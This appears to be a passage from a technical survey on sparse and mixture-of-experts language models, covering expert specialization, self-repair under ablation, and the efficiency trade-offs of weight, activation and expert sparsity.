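All four results can be true at once. The same expert can rank high at the end of every exam question, supply most of the model's features for one programming language, and respond most strongly to a narrow pattern. Much of the disagreement over whether experts "really" specialize is about which tokens to examine and whether to measure specialization by routing, features or peak output.

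Other disagreements are factual. One is whether a single short label covers most of an expert's work, and the stricter test on OLMoE favors superposed specialization. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may serve fewer domains, but nobody has run the same test on both. Another disagreement is whether a committee keeps the same experts across different kinds of text, and evidence from DeepSeek-V2-Lite suggests that it mostly does not. Whether sparser routing gives cleaner neurons remains open until someone repeats the probing with equal numbers of probes and comparable tokens.

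Changing a finished model gives more direct evidence of whether it depends on an expert for the subject that expert seems to serve, which observation alone cannot show. *What Gets Activated* (2026) compares raising and lowering the router weights of experts associated with a domain. Accuracy on mathematics was higher with raised weights than with lowered ones, and the difference ranged from 1.2 points in a Qwen model to 5.5 points in a DeepSeek model. Attributing this difference to specialization would also require evidence that the same change has less effect on accuracy when made to other experts that are used equally often.

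Even a well-controlled intervention on a finished model cannot show why its experts specialized. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ in the share of experts they run, but also in the number and size of their experts and in their training. Qiu and colleagues found that load balancing alone can also change routing patterns. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that load balancing limits models by working against their natural core, but examining three finished models cannot test that either. Separating these causes requires training models that differ in only one setting.

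## Self-repair in finished language models

Ablation can understate what a part of a model does. When an experimenter ablates one part, later parts receive different input, and their outputs can change in ways that make up for some of the loss. This *self-repair* happens within a single run of the model, without retraining.

### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's logit is the sum of every part's contribution, apart from a final rescaling. A part's *direct effect* is its own term in that sum. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the part and lets everything after it run as usual.

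Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If no later part reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the difference. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

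By this definition, exact duplicates do not count as self-repair. If four heads each contribute 1 logit, ablating one lowers the total from 4 to 3, and the other three still contribute 1 each. The model may still give the right answer because 3 logits are enough. An experimenter who records only accuracy can't distinguish this redundancy from self-repair.

### Backup heads

The first well-documented case of self-repair came from GPT-2 small. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this prediction to a circuit that ends in "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. It also found backup heads that take over when the experimenter disables the name movers, and negative heads that lower the score of the same name.

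Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this circuit again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, so they do part of the repair. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backup heads had gained, perhaps because other parts of the model reacted in turn.

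Backup heads show that more than three heads can move names. These heads may still be specialized, since several units can serve the same subtask and no other. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names in some ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes their role in only one kind of sentence. A backup head that also does unrelated work would be evidence against specialization, but these experiments did not look for one.

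### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more, a response called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logits at middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers, so the repair there was mostly due to weaker suppression rather than a later attention layer compensating.

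Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, the rest of the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount of compensation varied too much from token to token to be described by a fixed percentage. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

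### Rescaling by layer normalization

Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the division magnifies everything that is left. If nothing else reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

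If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent rescaling therefore repairs 0.19 logits, even though no other part of the model has taken over the head's function, so this repair is not evidence for or against specialization.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from skewing the average.

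Newer measurements suggest that rescaling is a side effect rather than the main mechanism. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80 percent as much. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5 percent of the compensation it examines to rescaling. However, its method reverses a signal instead of removing it, which may not shrink the residual stream.

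### Counterweights

Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is therefore 0.7, even though no part of the model has learned to replace the head.

Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the last MLP layer of several models. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 often made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect, though which neuron did so varied across prompts.

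According to Ahmad and colleagues, self-repair in general comes from connections that are already at work in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength λ of their signal from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). They then measured the contribution E of 81 later directions of activity:

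E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Of the 81 directions, 68 roughly followed a straight line. For 52 of them γ was negative, so their contribution rose steadily as the signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. The share of counterweights is not an estimate for models in general, because the researchers picked directions that promote or suppress words related to truth.

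They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit. Seven followed the line, all with a negative γ. This shows that these heads respond gradually, which fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads responded more strongly as more name movers were gone. A backup head with a negative γ can still support the right answer throughout. For example, with an own value of 1 and a γ of −0.4, a head contributes 0.6 logits normally and 1.0 at the neutral point.

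If a later part subtracts from the answer, and subtracts less after an earlier part is removed, that is compatible with specialization, because promoting an answer and suppressing it are different functions. However, the suppressing part may itself be a generalist if it acts on whichever token has the highest score.

### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the response into its sources in six Pythia models trained on the same text. On the name task, they ablated enough name-copying heads to remove about 0.8 logits directly. They counted two heads in each model as suppressors. All values in the table are in logits, and a negative loss means the right name's lead grew.

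| Parameters | Removed directly | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other parts | Restored by rescaling | Lost at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
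| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the two largest repaired about a third. The main source of the repair was weaker suppression at 410 million parameters but other parts at 1 and 1.4 billion. No single explanation easily fits this difference, unless those other parts include counterweights that the study did not identify.

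Heads in the largest model still react in useful ways. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Perhaps a response spread over many heads partly cancels itself out. The comparison covers one trained model per size and one kind of sentence. The Chinchilla model's 70 percent on factual prompts suggests that size alone doesn't determine the amount of repair.

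### Experts that replace one another

The evidence for self-repair in mixture-of-experts models is less direct, because most studies measure what the model loses and not how its later layers react. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the router had chosen and compared the damage with that from removing a matched control expert. It found no reliable selective loss on 64 prompts per concept. Compensation could explain this result, but for clock times the intact model was already 99.98 percent certain, so a small effect could easily go undetected.

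Removing some individual experts does change a model's predictions. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after a prompt about a patient's serious diagnosis from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

Averages can also hide such cases. When *From Observation to Intervention* removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in a single layer, the damage was small in early and middle layers, but in the last layer the average loss rose by 0.431 nats. The median token's loss changed by less than 0.02 nats in that layer, while the loss on the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens rose by more than 2.6 nats. Early layers may tolerate the removal for reasons other than self-repair, since removing an expert from the first layer moved the residual stream only about a fortieth as far as removing one from the last.

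If an experimenter blocks an expert before routing, the router picks another, a form of compensation that dense models lack. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* blocked up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in a model with 218 billion parameters, and accuracy on a general exam fell by only about 11 points. But blocking 16 experts associated with Arabic raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Heavy use across subjects was therefore a poor sign that an expert was irreplaceable.

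Replacement experts need not be copies of the ones they replace. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared the sets of experts that routers chose before and after models were merged. On the same input, the two sets' combined outputs had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. But the closest match between an expert that left the set and one that entered it averaged only 0.04 to 0.10. Experts common to both sets explain much of the similarity between the combined outputs, since random sets with the same overlap scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

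### Why self-repair arises

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without any form of dropout. Dropout had been an early suspected cause, and GPT-2's training included it. It can still increase tolerance to damage, as *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) found by dropping low-weight experts during training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without evidence, that training might sometimes break parts of a model by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way.

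Another idea is that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. On this view, a later head moves the name if an earlier head has not. Rushing and Nanda tested this by giving the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to move names. They also found heads whose direct effect shrinks when their own output is added to their input. But they saw little sign of repair for some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token.

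Counterweights may exist to restrain overconfident answers. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one peaked before the last layer and then fell. Gupta and colleagues found that suppression during training broadly followed the size of this overshoot. This is only a correlation, and the overshoot disappears from the averages when the right name is compared with the whole vocabulary instead of with the wrong name.

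Some repair may happen only because ablation can put the model in unnatural states. This can't explain all of it, because Ahmad and colleagues saw the proportional response within the natural range of activity. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they stored the weights of name-copying heads at low precision, which damages the heads but leaves them running.

### What ablation misses

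Under ablation, the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2 looks less than half as important as it does when measured by its direct effect. Backup heads are even easier to miss, because removing just one changes little. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablation, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94 percent, but this method requires the experimenter to know the main heads first.

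Measuring a part's direct effect on the output avoids compensation by later parts but leaves out everything the part does through them, so neither the direct effect nor the effect of ablating the part is enough alone. Holding the later parts at their normal outputs during the ablation shows how much of the difference between the two measurements comes from those parts reacting.

Compensation also distorts comparisons between models. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, similar direct damage led to a loss of 0.58 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model and no loss in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. If the same ablation harms a sparse model more than a dense one, the sparse model's parts may be more specialized, or the rest of its network may compensate less.

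Deleting part of a model may not remove the ability that part supports. Removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small left 89 percent of the correct name's lead over the wrong name. A developer who wants to remove an ability has to test the model again after the deletion and look for any other parts that now produce it.

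## What each kind of sparsity costs at scale

How efficient a sparse model looks depends on what a comparison holds equal. A model's total parameter count includes every position where it could have a weight. Its memory use depends on how many weights it stores, and its computation depends on how many it multiplies for each token. These three counts are the same in a dense model but not in a sparse one. The table gives them, in billions, for four models made up only of MLP layers, each with two weight matrices of equal size.

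| Model | Total parameters | Weights stored | Weights multiplied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight sparsity, 75 percent zeros | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of experts, 5 percent active | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Activation sparsity, 5 percent of neurons active | 20 | 20 | 1 to 10.5 |

The last row has a range because silent neurons can normally be identified only after computing every neuron's activity. That computation uses all of the first matrix, so the layer can skip only work in the second, though it can skip most of it.

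At equal computation per token, the mixture of experts has the largest advantage because it stores 20 times as many weights as the dense model. At equal memory, weight sparsity does best, although storing the positions of the nonzero weights takes extra space. If those weights are scattered, each position takes at least 3.2 bits at 75 percent sparsity and 11.4 bits when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At equal total parameters and with the same training text, a dense model should do best because it uses all its weights on every token. This ranking combines separate comparisons with dense models, since none of the studies below trains all three kinds of sparse model side by side.

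### What sparse weights are worth

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted the first one for weight sparsity, using 48 runs of the language model T5 and 112 runs of an image classifier. For a model with N nonzero weights, a share S of zeros and an amount D of training data, it has the form

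loss = (a · (1 − S)^b + c) · N^(−d) + (e/D)^f + g

where the other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity appears only in the term for model size, so a sparse model performs like a somewhat larger dense one, however much data both receive.

Each model started dense and lost its smallest weights between 25 and 75 percent of the way through training. The table gives three sizes for T5 as multiples of the final number of nonzero weights. The last column follows from the pruning schedule.

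| Sparsity | Size before pruning | Dense model with the same loss | Average size during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 2.63 | 3.63 |

A 75 percent sparse model therefore performs as well as a dense model with about twice its number of nonzero weights, or about half its total number of parameters, including zeros. Training it takes about as much computation as training that dense model, even if the zero weights require no computation.

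Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found that this match is general. When they used the average number of weights during training in the standard scaling law for dense models, the law also predicted the loss of sparse models. Pairs of sparse and dense models with the same average size and the same training text reached similar losses at final sparsities from 20 to 80 percent. On this evidence, pruning during training doesn't improve the loss for a given amount of computation, but it leaves a smaller model to store and run. At 87.5 percent, the T5 models did worse than their average size would suggest, so some of the computation used on weights that were later pruned was probably wasted.

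If the final size and the training computation are both fixed, sparsity starts to help when training is unusually long. Frantar and colleagues measured training length as a multiple of the length that makes the best use of computation in a dense model. For T5, 50 percent sparsity became the best choice at less than three times that length if zeros take no processing time, and at about 70 times if they take as much as other weights.

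A developer who already has a trained dense model can get a sparse one with less data by pruning it. Pruning trained image classifiers to 50 or 75 percent sparsity took between a fifth and a quarter of the data needed to train equally good sparse ones from scratch.

Limited training text changes how much sparsity helps, because repeating the same text helps less each time. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 training runs, with up to 16 passes over the data, in which sparsity stayed constant while the positions of the connections changed. The paper's fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 45 to 50 percent sparsity. Sparsity of roughly 60 to 75 percent is best for matching a dense model's lowest possible loss with less computation.

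The law predicts that, with 1.3 billion tokens of unique text, a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match the best dense model, which has 2.60 billion weights, with an eighth of the computation. This estimate excludes computation on zero weights. Including it at 60 percent sparsity would shrink the reduction to about threefold. The comparison also favors sparsity because a dense model approaches its lowest loss very slowly, so any method that gets there slightly sooner greatly reduces computation. The estimates for 13 and 130 billion tokens are less certain because the largest dataset used in the runs had 2.6 billion tokens.

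All three studies chose their sparsity levels for efficiency and measured how well the models performed, not whether their units specialized. These levels are far below 99.9 percent, the level used in the sparsest models with readable circuits. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results at 98.4 percent, which their formula does not capture. Yan and colleagues came closest to testing specialization at an efficient level, using a model with about a third of its weights nonzero. Its circuits proved unnecessary on two of four tasks.

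### Why scattered zeros save little time

A graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues explain that the processor also copies weights from memory in contiguous blocks, and that scattered zeros disrupt both steps. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so almost no block is empty and can be skipped, and the processor spends nearly all its time moving and multiplying zeros.

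The processor's general-purpose circuits can pick out individual weights, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. At least 94 percent of the weights would have to be zero for the general-purpose circuits to match the tensor cores, without counting the time it takes to find the nonzero weights. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that these circuits were faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.

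Sparse weights save even less compute during training. Each training step has three matrix multiplications of similar size: one to compute the outputs, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute the change in each weight. Sparse weights reduce the compute for the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the training procedure requires the full result to select which zero weights to make nonzero again. Unless the procedure approximates the third multiplication, training therefore takes at least a third as much compute as it does for a dense model of the same total size. This helps explain the large compute penalty of the weight-sparse transformers.

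Chips designed for scattered weights would solve only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues argue that such a chip would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit, which would leave less room for the circuits themselves.

Regular patterns of zeros suit existing hardware better than irregular ones. In the *2:4 pattern*, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and recent Nvidia processors can use this to run up to twice as fast. Gao and colleagues measured a smaller speedup. Frantar and colleagues tested how much such patterns reduce the benefit of sparsity in T5. The table shows the size of the dense model with the same loss, again as a multiple of the sparse model's number of nonzero weights.

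| Sparsity | Zeros anywhere | Fixed number in every 4 weights | Fixed number in every 8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.81 |

At 50 percent sparsity, the patterns do little or no harm, and the small differences may be noise. At 75 percent, they remove much of the benefit, probably because they leave too few options for where to keep connections. These options also matter for specialization, because a neuron can read exclusively from its relevant inputs only if the pattern allows it to keep them.

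### Silent neurons

Activation sparsity can also save less than a count of active neurons implies. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, a model with 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. The sparse model needs eight times as much memory for its MLP layers. If the eight active neurons were known in advance, it would need 128 times less computation in those layers than the dense model. If it has to compute all 8,192 activities first, it needs about four times as much.

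A small predictor could estimate in advance which neurons will be active, but its errors would add to the loss. Processing many tokens together also reduces the benefit, because different tokens activate different neurons. If 1,024 tokens each activated 8 of 8,192 neurons independently, about 63 percent of the neurons would be active for at least one token, and the processor would have to load all their weights. Activation sparsity therefore saves the most memory traffic when a device generates text for one person at a time.

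Choosing which neurons stay active also takes time. Gao and colleagues kept a quarter of the activations and found that the standard sorting method took up a significant part of each training step. Searching for a cutoff value was much faster. They also found that activity in the residual stream became more concentrated as they made the weights sparser, so weight sparsity may produce some activation sparsity without extra computation.

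Neurons were easier to describe in the model with eight active neurons per layer than in dense models. But that model was small and trained on children's stories, so it is weak evidence about the drawbacks or benefits of activation sparsity in a large model.

### How sparse should experts be?

An expert is a large, dense block of weights, so a processor can skip inactive experts completely and still use its tensor cores for the active ones. This makes expert sparsity much easier to turn into real savings. Studies of the best sparsity ratio give very different answers because they hold different quantities fixed.

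In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) held total parameters and training computation fixed. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, the best models used about 20 percent of their parameters per token. At 2 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts models beat a dense model when about 15 to 48 percent of their parameters were active.

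The best of these models used 4.6 times as much training text as the dense one, since each token took less computation. When Li and colleagues removed this advantage by training on a smaller dataset repeatedly, the mixture-of-experts models still had lower loss than the dense ones. On MMLU, however, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 32.9 when trained on unique text but only 24.6, about the level of guessing, when trained with repetition. A dense model with about twice the training computation scored 31.3. Repetition lowered scores less on other tests and raised them on a few, so with equal resources, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models is clearer in loss than in knowledge.

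Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, let total parameters grow and fitted a scaling law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. For a fixed number of arithmetic operations, predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to about 98.5 percent inactive parameters, the limit of their data. They do not expect the trend to continue to 100 percent.

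The two results are compatible. A model with 7 billion parameters and 5 percent active uses only 350 million of them per token, which may be too few. If the developer instead keeps 1.4 billion parameters active, going from 20 to 5 percent active means growing the model from 7 to 28 billion parameters, and the extra capacity lowers the loss.

That extra capacity needs memory and slows the hardware. A sequence of 4,096 tokens gives each expert 256 tokens on average if 8 of 128 experts run for each token, but only 85 if 8 of 384 run, and processors handle small batches inefficiently. The experts also exchange more data between processors. In Sarkar and colleagues' performance model for 512 processors, each useful operation took 1.70 times as long in the sparsest design as in the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces increased the time per operation by a factor of up to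 2.66.

They then fixed the hardware instead of the number of operations, assuming 32 Nvidia B200 processors for five days. The best design was no longer the sparsest one, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower. Training models with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs can reverse when they are compared by processor time instead of arithmetic.

### The ratios in current models

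Open-weight models have moved well below Li and colleagues' 20 percent. The table uses figures from two surveys, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026). Its expert counts exclude shared experts, which run for every token, but its parameter counts include them.

| Model | Released | Experts active | Parameters active | Share of parameters |
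|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (larger version) | April 2024 | 2 of 8 | 39 of 141 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 8 of 256 | 37 of 671 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | May 2025 | 8 of 128 | 22 of 235 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 8 of 384 | 32.6 of 1,040 billion | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4 of 128 | 5.1 of 117 billion | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 10 of 512 | 3 of 80 billion | 3.8% |
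| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 8 of 256 | 10 of 229 billion | 4.4% |

The share of parameters active at a time has stayed in the same range in a leading model of late 2026. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that about 104 billion of them, or 3.7 percent, are active at a time. The model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks. Severe expert sparsity is therefore compatible with strong performance, but the inactive parameters still take up memory. At 16 bits per weight, the model needs about 5.6 terabytes, compared with about 0.2 for a dense model with 104 billion parameters.

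The share of active parameters is usually higher than the share of active experts. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, 8 of 128 experts is 6.25 percent, but attention layers and word representations run for every token. Li's survey gives the approximate rule

active parameters = always-active parameters + (active experts / all experts) · expert parameters

An active parameter count of 22 billion and a total of 235 billion imply about 227 billion expert parameters and 8 billion that always run. Each token uses those 8 billion plus about 14 billion expert parameters, or 9.4 percent of the total.

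A weight-sparse model of the same total size with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would use 235 million weights on every token, about 94 times fewer than the mixture-of-experts model. The difference is larger for a single neuron. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a neuron in the weight-sparse model reads from about four of them, while a neuron inside an active expert can read from all 4,096. Expert sparsity at this level limits which neurons run, but does not stop an active neuron from mixing many features.

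Developers seem to have chosen these ratios mainly for efficiency. Li's survey describes Kimi K2's high sparsity as a way to add capacity without more computation per token, and gpt-oss-120b's small active share as suited to local use. Specialization mattered more in choosing the size of the experts. DeepSeek's designers split large experts into smaller ones so the router could combine them more precisely, and added shared experts to hold common knowledge that the other experts would duplicate.

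Researchers have measured specialization at these ratios in finished models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they can't tell from those measurements whether the ratio caused the specialization. At a similar ratio, only training with expert pools produced groups of experts that work on their own, and it lowered benchmark scores by about one point.

Li and colleagues conjecture that their best range, with around 20 percent of parameters active, also produces the most specialized experts. They suggest that a model with less than 10 percent active has too few parameters to store knowledge well, and that one with more than 50 percent active has too many experts working at once. They did not test this. The lower limit probably depends on the number of active parameters rather than their share, since Kimi K3.1 Pro activates only 3.7 percent of its parameters but that amounts to 104 billion. Researchers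 could test the conjecture directly on the released models, which have the same total size but activation rates from 8.7 to 58 percent. Ablating the experts in each model and comparing the damage across subjects would show whether specialization peaks where the loss is lowest.
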